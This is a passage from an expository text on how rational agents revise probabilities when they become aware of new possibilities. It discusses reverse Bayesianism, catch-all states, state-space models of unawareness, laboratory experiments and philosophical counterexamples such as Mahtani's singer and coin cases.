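The conservationist's discovery is a refinement if her old states left open what else the moth might do, and an expansion if they assumed the moth was harmless. Her original table doesn't show which she meant, and she ends up with four states either way, but her probabilities change differently. In a refinement, her old probability of 0.75 covered both pest and no pest, so she can keep it and only has to divide it between the two. In an expansion, it covered only the harmless moth. Her old probabilities already added up to 1, so they have to shrink to leave some probability for the new states.

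### Whether every expansion is a refinement

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that there are no genuine expansions, at least for an orthodox Bayesian. Someone has received a book, still wrapped, and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. This person has never heard of short stories and later finds out about them. That looks like an expansion, because a collection of short stories is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. De Canson's argument against this reading goes roughly as follows:

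1. A rational agent that has an opinion about a claim also has an opinion about its denial. The mathematics of probability requires this.
2. On the orthodox interpretation, the whole space of possibilities stands for what is necessarily true, and that doesn't change when somebody discovers a new genre.
3. It isn't necessarily true that the book is a novel or a collection of poems.
4. So the reader already had an opinion about the denial, "it is something else".

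When the reader discovers short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again", while "novel" and "poems" stay the same. De Canson describes awareness growth in general as an increase in discernment. The reader used to group all the other genres together and can now distinguish one of them from the rest.

"Something else" is a catch-all, a placeholder for whatever the agent hasn't thought of. Most philosophers who have discussed catch-alls think they are defective. The objection is that nobody knows which possibilities a catch-all covers, so nobody can work out how the evidence bears on it, and any probability for it would be arbitrary.

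De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it exactly. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the reader has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. Physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon have some reason to think that nobody has formulated the right theory yet.

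It is also hard to say what makes a catch-all less intelligible than other claims. The reader can't list every book that is neither a novel nor poetry, but can't list every novel either. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand those two no better than "something else". Many ordinary claims are also hard to assign a probability to. The reader may have no idea, for example, whether a novel is more likely than poems. If that difficulty were a reason to exclude a claim, Bayesians would have to stop studying much of what interests them.

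Steele and Stefánsson instead question whether the agent has the catch-all in mind at all. They accept that sensible people often reason about things they can't specify. But a full catch-all covers every other way the world might be. To grasp it, an agent would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, so that it could subtract the ones it knows, and it isn't clear that such a set makes sense. An analyst who knows more than the agent could add a column for the catch-all and say that the agent implicitly gave it probability zero, but Steele and Stefánsson want to describe the agent's own reasoning, not how it looks to someone who knows more. Many agents don't suspect that anything is missing. For those that do, Steele and Stefánsson use a narrower placeholder, which stands only for things the agent thinks it may have left out.

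De Canson seems right that catch-alls are no worse than many other claims people have opinions about. But the argument from orthodoxy is about what a rational agent must have an opinion on, and it gives no reason to think that the tenant or the conservationist actually had an opinion about a catch-all. This matters because the coherence argument needs a complete list of possibilities. If every agent's list included a catch-all, it would be complete from the start, though coarse. An analyst who adds "something else" to an agent's old list after the discovery may be crediting the agent with an opinion it never held. Better evidence of that opinion would be something the agent did before the discovery, such as keeping money in reserve for surprises it couldn't name. Even an agent with a settled attitude to "something else" has not yet decided what it thinks of the specific possibilities this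 covers, such as short stories.

### Lists that are too coarse and lists that leave things out

In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2016) distinguishes two ways an agent's list of states or outcomes can fall short. It can be too coarse, grouping different possibilities together, or it can fail to be exhaustive, leaving some out. His example is a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The entries for states below are Dietrich's, and those for outcomes are similar cases added for comparison.

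| | Too coarse | Not exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| States | Thinks of a tsunami, but not of the direction it might come from | Doesn't think of tsunamis |
| Outcomes | Thinks of "an accident", but doesn't separate a brief shutdown from an evacuation | Doesn't think of losing the island's fishing grounds |

In Karni and Vierø's model, agents can discover new outcomes but can't split an old one into more specific ones. The model would have to treat "cactus eradicated, native plants ruined" as a new outcome, even if the conservationist had just never asked what else eradication might involve. Dietrich's framework allows it to be described as either a new outcome or a more specific version of an old one.

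Separating states from outcomes also shows that the description of one can be too coarse for the other. Suppose a bet makes the agent rich if a coin lands heads and poor if it lands tails. An agent that distinguishes being rich from being poor, but has no separate states for heads and tails, cannot represent this bet, because one state would need to have two outcomes. Dietrich's model does not predict what such an agent would choose unless one adds an assumption about whether it ignores the bet or misperceives it. He suggests that agents may tend to form the concepts that their real options require, which is plausible for coin tosses but less so for tsunamis.

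A change in awareness can also change whether an agent sees an act as risky. In one of Dietrich's diagrams, the agent first sees an act as a gamble, with different outcomes in two states. After its awareness shifts, it sees the same act as yielding one outcome for certain. Someone who watched the agent accept the act both times would learn little about its attitude to risk without knowing how it saw the act each time.

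### Why one set of states is not enough

Dietrich can draw these comparisons because he uses two lists of states, the agent's own and a full list for an outside observer. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, show that standard models, which use a single list for both, cannot represent unawareness.

A story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson illustrates the problem. Last night there was a human intruder, a canine intruder or no intruder. The dog would have barked at a human, and the cat would have howled at a dog. The night was quiet, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson doesn't notice what the silence implies and still considers all three states possible. He doesn't know whether there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he still considers it possible that the dog barked, and in that state he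 would know there was a human intruder. This double ignorance made some economists think that such models could represent unawareness.

But in the model, Watson is unaware of a human intruder only on the quiet night, so the event that he is unaware of one is the same set of states as "nobody came". Watson never knows that nobody came, and in every state he knows that he doesn't know it, which counts as being aware of that event. So the model makes him aware that he is unaware of a human intruder in particular. This is absurd, because he might suspect that he has missed something, but he could hardly say what.

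The proof given earlier derived a contradiction from four assumptions, one of which was that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Giving up that assumption doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues show that the other three already imply that an agent that is unaware of anything doesn't know even the trivial truth that some state or other obtains. Suppose we also require, very weakly, that an agent that is aware of rain knows that if it rains, it rains. This, too, is true in every state. A standard model identifies a fact with the set of states in which it holds, so in the model these two trivial truths are the same fact. An agent that doesn't know one doesn't know the other, and therefore isn't aware of rain. The same reasoning applies to everything else, so in a standard model an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. The model therefore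 doesn't allow non-trivial unawareness, meaning unawareness of some things but not others.

Rathke (2023) disputes this in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replying that an unaware agent wouldn't know everything that is true in every state, so this assumption can't count against the standard model. The paper also proposes a revised version of the standard model that leaves room for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one of them but can represent the other two. The result is therefore best read as a warning about one demanding notion, on which an unaware agent knows nothing about the thing it is unaware of. This notion fits the conservationist before she saw the moth settle.

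*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004) avoids the problem by using a family of state spaces, one for each vocabulary that an agent might have. Suppose there are three facts, p, q and r, each of which may be true or false. The space that can express all three has eight states. Three spaces can express two of the facts and have four states each, three can express one and have two states each, and one can express none and has a single state, which makes 27 states in total. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, obtained by deleting the facts that the poorer space can't express.

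In this family, r is true in nine states, false in nine, and neither true nor false in the remaining nine, because the vocabulary of those states doesn't include r. An agent is unaware of r when every state it considers possible is among those last nine. r can still be true in the actual state.

This blocks the contradiction without giving up any of the four assumptions. The proof relied on "she does not know that she is unaware of the pest" being true in every state. In the family, it is true only in states whose vocabulary includes pests. The conservationist considers only states that lack that vocabulary, so she has no reason to know it.

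The approach suits refinement better than expansion. Each state in a richer space needs a counterpart in the poorer one. If a state says the moth becomes a pest, we can find its counterpart by deleting the part about pests. Counterparts are harder to find for the five states that a third outcome adds in Karni and Vierø's construction. If act 1 leads to the new outcome z, and the old vocabulary has only x and y, the old space would need a state in which act 1 leads to neither. That state is again a catch-all, though here the analyst can include it in the model without the agent ever considering it.

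### What to record before judging an agent

Once there are several vocabularies, an analyst has to keep track of who has which. Schipper gives the example of a firm with shares worth $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would cut this by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At $100 a share, the owner thinks that selling can't lose money, and the buyer thinks the same of buying. Each also knows that the other hasn't thought of the possibility they themselves have in mind, so each pictures the other as aware of neither. Only the analyst can describe the whole situation, and calling the owner or the buyer foolish would mean judging them by a full list of possibilities that neither had.

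So the record for any agent whose awareness has grown should cover:

- Acts: which options are new, and which were available but overlooked.
- Outcomes: which are new, and which are old ones that the agent has split.
- Links: which connections between known acts and known outcomes the agent had considered and ruled out, and which it had never considered.
- Vocabulary: who could describe each of these before the discovery, including the agent, anyone trading with it and the observer.

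The conservationist gains no new acts, but the two outcomes in which native plants are ruined are new, unless her earlier ideas of eradication and waste already allowed for that damage. She had never considered the link between the moth and native plants. She couldn't have described the danger until she saw the moth settle, though an entomologist selling her the moths might have been able to.

Dietrich points out that the states and outcomes in a model are often the observer's hypothesis about how the agent sees the world. The observer might base it on how somebody presented the choice, on what the agent says when asked, or on what it chooses. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) provides a test based on choices, which works like the lawsuit contracts. An agent is unaware of an event if its choices ignore both what it would receive if the event happened and what it would receive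 if it didn't. Like a trader offering a bet, the experimenter has to avoid making the agent aware of the event.

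## Carrying old probabilities over

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that consumer theory could not handle new products, because someone who knew all of a shopper's preferences among existing goods would still know nothing about what the shopper would want once a new good appeared. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, quote this complaint and present their theory as a partial answer. Under their rule, reverse Bayesianism, becoming aware of new possibilities leaves the probability ratios among the old ones unchanged.

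Suppose an agent gives three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It then discovers a fourth state, outside the other three, and gives it 0.2. The agent divides the remaining 0.8 among the old states in their original proportions of 6 to 3 to 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | not conceived |
| After, if the new state gets 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
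| After, if the new state gets 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If the new state gets probability n, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − n. With n = 0.2, state 1 drops from 0.6 to 0.48. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayesian conditionalization would undo this change. If the agent later learned that the new state was false, conditionalization would give state 1 a probability of 0.48/0.8, which is the original 0.6.

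Both lower rows obey the rule. It determines how the agent should divide the probability that remains after it gives some to the new state, but not how much the new state should get.

### The axioms and how they force the ratios

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the agent's preferences over all the ways of assigning lotteries to states. Write f ≽ g if the agent finds f at least as good as g before the discovery, and f ≽* g if it does so afterwards. Let S be the set of old states with positive probability. For a new outcome, the axioms are:

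- Expected utility at each level: both before and after, preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy independence. The agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state it considers possible, and it is not indifferent among everything.
- Invariant risk preferences: for any lotteries p and q over the old outcomes, p ≽ q exactly when p ≽* q.
- Awareness consistency: suppose f* matches f on S, g* matches g on S, and f* and g* match each other on every new state. Then f ≽ g exactly when f* ≽* g*.

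Two bets illustrate awareness consistency. One gives a 50% chance of the best old prize in state 1, and the other gives that prize for certain in state 2. Both otherwise give the worst prize. If state 1 has probability 0.6 and state 2 has probability 0.3, each bet offers a 0.3 chance of the best old prize, so the agent is indifferent. After the discovery, both bets also give the worst prize in the new state, so awareness consistency requires the agent to remain indifferent. That is possible only if state 1 is still twice as probable as state 2.

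The general proof follows the same lines. Let π and π* be the agent's probabilities before and after, and U its utility function. Whatever f* and g* give in the new states is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves

f ≽ g exactly when Σ π(s)U(f(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)U(g(s)),

f* ≽* g* exactly when Σ π*(s)U(f(s)) ≥ Σ π*(s)U(g(s)),

with every sum running over the states in S. Awareness consistency requires the two inequalities to hold for the same pairs of acts. But only one set of probabilities adding up to 1 can represent a given set of preferences of this kind. So π and π* must agree on S once π* is rescaled:

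π(s) = π*(s) / π*(S).

Conversely, an agent satisfies all the axioms if it maximizes expected utility at both levels, values the old outcomes as before and keeps the old ratios.

The axiom of invariant risk preferences is unnecessary. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, credit Dominiak and Tserenjigmid with showing that it follows from the other axioms. Suppose f gives lottery p in every old state and g gives lottery q. Awareness consistency preserves the agent's ranking of f and g on the old states. Since the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state, it must rank p and q as before. Awareness consistency therefore preserves the agent's old risk preferences as well as its old probability ratios, though whether risk preferences ought to stay fixed is a separate question.

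Much therefore depends on awareness consistency. Karni and Vierø compare it to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts agree don't affect the choice between them. The resemblance makes the axiom attractive, but Savage's principle applies to an agent's preferences at one time, while awareness consistency relates its preferences before it conceived of the new state to its preferences afterward. Someone could accept the sure-thing principle at both times and still think the discovery had taught them something about the old states, and philosophers have offered counterexamples of this sort.

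### New acts and other refinements

When the discovery is a new act, every old state s splits into a group of finer states, E(s), one for each outcome the new act might have. Karni and Vierø's consistency axiom for this case concerns bets that differ on just two old states, s and t. The agent has to rank them as it ranks bets that differ in the same way on the groups E(s) and E(t). By the same kind of cancellation as before,

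π(s)/π(t) = π*(E(s))/π*(E(t)).

Together, the groups cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 1. Each group therefore keeps exactly the probability of the state it came from. If the agent with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 discovers an act that may succeed or fail, it might split 0.6 into 0.45 and 0.15, 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.1 into 0.08 and 0.02. Other splits would be just as acceptable, as long as each pair adds up to the original probability.

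The same arithmetic makes sense for any refinement, though Karni and Vierø prove it only for new acts. For example, the conservationist gave a 0.75 chance to the moth eating the cactus and has now thought of pests. Suppose she puts the chance of a pest at 0.2 and her utilities haven't changed. If her discovery is a refinement, the chance that the moth eats the cactus stays at 0.75, and releasing the moth is worth 70 − 60 = 10, so she releases it.

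If it is an expansion, the probabilities of her old states shrink to 0.6 and 0.2, and she can divide the remaining 0.2 as she likes between a pest that eats the cactus and a pest that doesn't. The total probability that the moth eats the cactus could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, and the value of releasing the moth anything from −8 to 16. So even once she has set the probability of a pest at 0.2, whether the rule determines what she should do depends on how an analyst describes her old states.

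Karni and Vierø also cover the case where an agent discovers a new link between a known act and a known outcome. States that had probability zero become possible, and the probabilities of the other states shrink in proportion, just as they do when new states are added. If the agent instead learns that a link it believed in doesn't exist, some states drop out and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion, which is ordinary conditionalization.

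### Where the new probabilities come from

Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't predict the new state's probability. They admit this may look like a serious limitation, but they don't think it is one, because Bayesian theory doesn't specify what an agent's prior should be either. Savage recovered the prior from the agent's preferences, and one could recover the new probabilities the same way, from preferences over the enlarged set of acts.

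This is a fair reply to anyone who holds the theory to a higher standard than Bayesianism. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to forecast what an agent will do, because every discovery requires at least one new number that an observer can't infer from the agent's past behaviour.

Often the original axioms and one new number aren't enough to determine the new probabilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) propose adding act independence, the assumption that the outcome of each act is statistically independent of the outcome of any other. Suppose the conservationist discovers a chemical treatment with a 0.4 chance of working. Under act independence, each old state splits in the same proportion. The 0.75 probability that the moth works becomes 0.30 that both work and 0.45 that only the moth works. The remaining 0.25 becomes 0.10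 that only the chemical works and 0.15 that neither does.

Act independence is a claim about the particular acts. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible that whether fracking contaminates groundwater is independent of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. It is not plausible for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. When the acts are correlated, the agent needs to know the correlation as well. If the new act has probability δ of a given outcome, an old state has probability p, and the correlation between them is ρ, the new state in which both hold has probability

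δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

If the moth and the chemical both do better in dry weather, say with a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both work is about 0.36 instead of 0.30.

A new outcome can require still more information, since several acts might lead to it at once. Suppose one act leads to it with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2. If the acts are independent, the old states keep a total probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Otherwise, the agent also has to know the probability that both acts lead to the new outcome. Act independence helps to distribute the new probability, but it doesn't determine how large that probability is. In all these results, Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent learns figures like the 0.4 in the course of the discovery.

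They also mention Chambers and Hayashi's criticism that, when the discovery is a new outcome, the theory doesn't yield definite predictions about choices among acts that people can really perform. This isn't surprising, because the bets used to derive the ratios were imaginary and chosen to pay the same in every new state, which real options seldom do.

### Discoveries that rule something out

The original theorem for new outcomes assumes that every state the agent thought possible is still possible after the discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø drop this assumption. In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he is sure to be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month, and otherwise he will be ready next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive.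 If he takes it, he may never compete again, which had not occurred to him, and he certainly won't compete next month, because he will be in rehabilitation.

The revised axiom compares only acts that have the same outcomes in the states the discovery rules out. Otherwise, one act may have been preferred to another only because of its outcome in a state now known to be impossible. The ratio rule then applies to the original states that remain. Suppose the agent with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 makes a discovery that adds a new state and eliminates state 2. The probabilities of states 1 and 3 must stay in the ratio 6 to 1. One way to do this is to add the new state at 0.2, which gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.2, and then conditionalize on state 2 being false. This gives about 0.63 for state 1, 0.11 for state 3 and 0.26 for the new state.

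Doing this in one step or two can lead to the same final beliefs, but the timing may affect what the agent does. For example, an athlete may still take the drug if he has realized that he might never compete again but has not yet realized that he can't compete next month.

In the athlete's case, only one of his two old states survives, so there is no ratio left to preserve and any probability for "never compete again" is consistent with the rule. What a discovery rules out also depends partly on the agent. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø point out that some people think modern genetics refutes Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during life, while others find the two compatible. Two agents could therefore start with the same probabilities, make the same discovery, follow the same rule and end up with very different probabilities.

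### Evidence the agent could not have anticipated

People often discover something and get evidence about it at the same time. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient waiting for a diagnosis. He gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests have ruled out C2. The patient can't conditionalize on this, because he had no probability for "A, B or C1".

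Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, treats the patient as if he had taken two steps. He first extends his probabilities to the new distinctions without changing the old ones. He might split C evenly, with 1/8 for each variant. He then conditionalizes on C2 being false, dividing the remaining probabilities by 7/8. A ends up at 4/7, B at 2/7 and C1 at 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, and both are more likely than before, while C has fallen from 1/4 to 1/7. The even split was the patient's own choice, and with other splits A could end up anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3.

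Nobody can observe the intermediate step, so Piermont also gives a test that uses only the probabilities before and after. Anything the agent thought impossible must stay impossible. If the evidence rules out no part of E, E cannot become less likely relative to any other old possibility F. If it rules out no part of F either, the ratio of their probabilities must stay the same. So if the patient was indifferent between insuring against A and insuring against B, he must remain so. He may stop preferring cover against C to cover against A. But if he preferred a policy covering both A and B to one covering C, he can't switch to the policy for C.

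For refinements, reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the evidence rules nothing out. At the other extreme, the evidence rules out part, but not all, of every old possibility. Piermont proves that the rule then requires only that what was impossible stays impossible. Suppose the agent with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes aware of a further feature of the world and learns at once that it is present. Of those probabilities, the agent may assign 0.01, 0.01 and 0.08 to the parts of the three states where the feature is present. Conditionalizing on the feature then gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which the rule allows.

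Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift, but it can be mundane. The conservationist gets evidence of this kind when she sees a moth on a native plant, because the sighting is compatible with the moth eating the cactus and with its not eating it, and she had no earlier opinion about native plants. She might reasonably conclude that moths that like native plants will be less interested in cactus. Neither the ratio rule nor Piermont's extension determines how far her 0.75 should fall.

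### Ratios without expected utility

Karni and Vierø's paper on probabilistic sophistication derives the ratio rule for agents that don't maximize expected utility. A probabilistically sophisticated agent uses a single set of probabilities to turn each act into a lottery over outcomes, and it prefers lotteries that give higher chances of better prizes. But it can weigh chances in ways that violate the independence axiom, as many people do in experiments.

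The derivation compares a bet with a lottery. The bet gives the best prize in state 1 and the worst prize otherwise. The lottery gives the best prize with a chance of 0.6 in every state, and the agent is indifferent between the two because state 1 has a probability of 0.6. Suppose the agent then discovers a new state with probability n, where both options give the lottery. Karni and Vierø's axiom requires the agent to remain indifferent. The bet now gives the best prize with a chance of π*(state 1) + 0.6n, which must equal the lottery's 0.6, so π*(state 1) = 0.6(1 − n). If n is 0.2, state 1 gets 0.48, the same result as before.

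So if an agent keeps the ratios between its old probabilities, that is no evidence that it maximizes expected utility. The person who paid a penny to move Yudkowsky's switch and another to move it back could keep those ratios too.

### What people did in the laboratory

Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, ran what they believe were the first experiments on how people revise beliefs after unforeseen events. In one, 344 people at two German universities watched 20 draws from an urn holding 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They didn't know the number of balls or the mix. After the participants estimated the probability of each prize, the experimenters brought out a second urn, showed them a prize they had not seen before, and poured the second urn's 15 balls into the first. The participants then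 estimated all three probabilities, with money at stake.

The new prize was either low (15 tokens) or high (375). Some participants had been told that the original urn contained exactly two prizes, and others that new balls might be added at any point. Even in the second group, 182 of 193 gave estimates for the two known prizes that left no probability for anything else, so the new prize seems to have surprised participants as intended.

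On average the ratio between the old prizes barely changed, with a mean change between −0.04 and 0.02 in all four groups. A Bayesian test favoured "no change" in each group, by factors of roughly 7 to 16. A conventional test did detect a shift in one group, those who had the warning and then saw the high prize. In that group 61 people raised the ratio and 29 lowered it, though mostly by small amounts. People did lower their estimates of the old prizes' probabilities, by about 0.08 to 0.10 for one and 0.11 to 0.14 for the other. Given the true contents of the urn, those probabilities fell by 0.08 and 0.12.

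Individuals varied more than the averages show. Only 68 of the 343 people in the analysis kept exactly the same ratio, and the rest moved it a little in one direction or the other. This supports reverse Bayesianism more as a description of the typical response than as a rule that individuals follow.

The other experiment had 174 participants at the University of Warwick instead of the planned 300, because the COVID-19 pandemic cut it short. Participants drew 30 marbles with replacement from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour, including colours they had not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios just before and just after a third or fourth colour appeared. Two of the nine comparisons showed a significant change before correction for multiple testing, but none did after correction. Many participants did not change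 any of their estimates when the new colour appeared, perhaps because a button let them re-enter the previous figures.

Both designs made the ratio rule easy to follow. In the German experiment, people could see that nobody had touched the old balls, so keeping the ratio was correct, but an inattentive person would also have kept it. In *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration for a follow-up experiment, Becker (2023) concedes that reverse Bayesian updating had been indistinguishable from a null result. In the follow-up, 241 people took 40 draws from each of three urns, knowing that the contents might change after a certain point. Half of them also knew that any new mix would have five equally likely colours.

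The published version of the research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports a more qualified result. People keep the old ratios when part of the old world survives in the new one, but when the whole set-up might have changed, they eventually abandon their old beliefs for completely different ones. That seems sensible, and it suggests that people apply the ratio rule only when they think the old part of the world is intact. These experiments don't test very deep unawareness, since all the participants knew that marbles come in other colours.

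### What a defender of the coherence argument gains

The theorem shows that an agent can maximize expected utility both before and after a discovery, with the same utilities for old outcomes and the same probability ratios among old states. A single unforeseen possibility therefore does not invalidate the whole framework.

But the coherence argument needs some pressure that makes agents follow this pattern, and the theorem doesn't supply any. It assumes awareness consistency, as well as expected utility at each level of awareness, including complete preferences. An agent that moves from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, with 0.2 for the new state, can maximize expected utility at both times. It violates only the axiom that links the two times. The proof involves no trades or losses, so a defender of the coherence argument who wants to call this agent exploitable needs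 a separate argument.

Piermont shows that a single assignment of probabilities can reproduce an agent's beliefs at every stage of a series of discoveries, provided the agent follows extended Bayesianism at each one and never meets evidence it had considered impossible. The assignment covers everything the agent can conceive of at the end. To recover the agent's beliefs at an earlier stage, an observer ignores the distinctions the agent couldn't yet draw and conditionalizes on what it had learned by then. However, the observer can construct the assignment only after the last discovery, because it covers possibilities that no one had thought of at the start.

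The gain for forecasting is small. An observer who knows the agent's old probabilities and utilities, and who trusts the linking axioms, can predict how it will choose between two options that give old outcomes in the old states and match each other in every new state. This doesn't cover the conservationist's choice, because releasing the moth may ruin native plants and continuing to uproot the cactus by hand won't.

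## Checking when the old ratios should change

Karni and Vierø proved their rule for states, which exclude one another. Some philosophers apply it more widely. Richard Bradley, for example, thinks an agent should keep the ratios between the probabilities of all the claims it already had opinions about, even when those claims overlap. People reason with overlapping claims all the time, but applying the rule to them soon causes problems.

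### The singer and the coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a guest staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and assigns probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to it being Bob. The guest also assigns 1/2 to the singer being a tenant, because Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of. The guest then realizes that there might be a second tenant.

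"Bob" and "a tenant" had the same probability before, so under the rule they must have the same probability now. But "a tenant" now covers two incompatible cases:

P(a tenant) = P(Bob) + P(second tenant).

So the second tenant has to get zero. Applying the rule only to claims that exclude each other doesn't help. "Landlord" excludes both "a tenant" and "Bob" and was as likely as each of them, so the rule keeps all three equally likely. Since "landlord" and "a tenant" cover every case, all three stay at 1/2, which leaves nothing for the second tenant. The guest also can't start the second tenant at zero and raise the probability later, because conditionalization never raises a probability from zero.

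This doesn't refute Karni and Vierø's theorem, which doesn't settle whether the second of the guest's two original states was "Bob is singing" or "a tenant is singing". If it was "Bob is singing", the discovery is an expansion, and the probabilities for the landlord and Bob fall in proportion, perhaps to 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the new tenant. If it was "a tenant is singing", the discovery is a refinement, and the landlord's probability stays at 0.5. Treating the discovery as an expansion seems better here, because a second tenant makes it more likely that the singer is a tenant.

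Mahtani's second case shows that this can't be the general policy. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 1/2 to heads, 1/2 to tails and 1/2 to "lion". Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. You should obviously keep heads and tails at 1/2 and take the probability of Stonehenge out of the 1/2 you gave to "lion".

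| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Second tenant, or Stonehenge | Any tenant, or tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | not conceived | 0.5 |
| Sensible for the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sensible for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The 0.2 is only for illustration. The two cases have the same numbers and the same logical relations, but the agent should preserve different ratios in each. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could get both cases right.

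The two cases differ in where the old probabilities came from. Tails had 1/2 because the coin is fair, and "lion" had 1/2 only because you thought it was equivalent to tails. In the flat, Bob had 1/2 because two people might have been singing, and "a tenant" took its 1/2 from the probability that it was Bob. When the discovery separates the two claims, the one with its own support should keep its ratio.

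Mahtani instead suggests that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. Suppose the guest runs the kitchen tap, the shower falters, and the singer shouts that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, but a close friend who had often stayed in that cosy flat would be astonished. Both had been considering only the landlord and Bob, so Mahtani argues that they must already have had different attitudes to the possibility of a second tenant. If those attitudes were probabilities, ordinary conditionalization may explain how the guest's probabilities then change. The tone of the singing makes a tenant more likely, whereas seeing a Stonehenge coin doesn't make tails more likely.

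This is plausible for things that have slipped someone's mind, and Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts. But the friend's belief that Bob and the landlord shared all their news could explain the astonishment by itself, without any hidden opinion about a second tenant.

### Discoveries that are evidence about the old possibilities

The ratios can also change because the new possibility bears on the old ones. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives an example. Your partner says she is working late, but you then see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't crossed your mind. An affair now seems less likely, relative to warm friendship, than it did before.

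Suppose you first gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and each alternative 0.1. You now give the party 0.5 and assume that the people planning it would be friends or acquaintances, not lovers.

| | Affair | Warm friends | Acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After, without a party | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After, with a party | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After, in total | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

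An affair was eight times as likely as warm friendship and is now slightly less likely. Yet in the row without a party, the ratio is still 8 to 1. So a defender can say that the old states were "affair, no party" and "warm friends, no party", and that the ratio between them hasn't changed. This defence relies on a requirement that Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, which says that the old probabilities should stay the same conditional on how things were before. They leave open whether it holds for every expansion of awareness.

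They reject it for refinements, because of a case where this defence isn't available. You are wondering what a cinema is showing tonight. It might be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Then you realise that, since your French and German are poor, it matters whether the dialogue is easy or hard. You take the owner to be simple-minded, so you expect easy dialogue, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. If you put easy dialogue at 0.8, a thriller at 0.7 given easy dialogue and at 0.2 given hard dialogue, then

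P(thriller) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Before this, you might have given a thriller a probability of 0.5. Every old possibility has split in two and no new ones lie outside them, so conditioning on the old possibilities makes no difference. The ratio rule and Awareness Rigidity both require the probability to stay at 0.5. Piermont's extended rule does too, since nothing has ruled out any part of the old possibilities.

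A critic could reply that you should have expected a thriller all along and are only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson accept that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but they point out that you hadn't yet thought of dialogue as easy or hard, which seems right. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a paper on how beliefs change as awareness grows, gives a purer case in which a mathematician hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and learns nothing else. The mathematician may still change both their methods of proof and their beliefs about what is true.

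### Three political positions that turn out to be four

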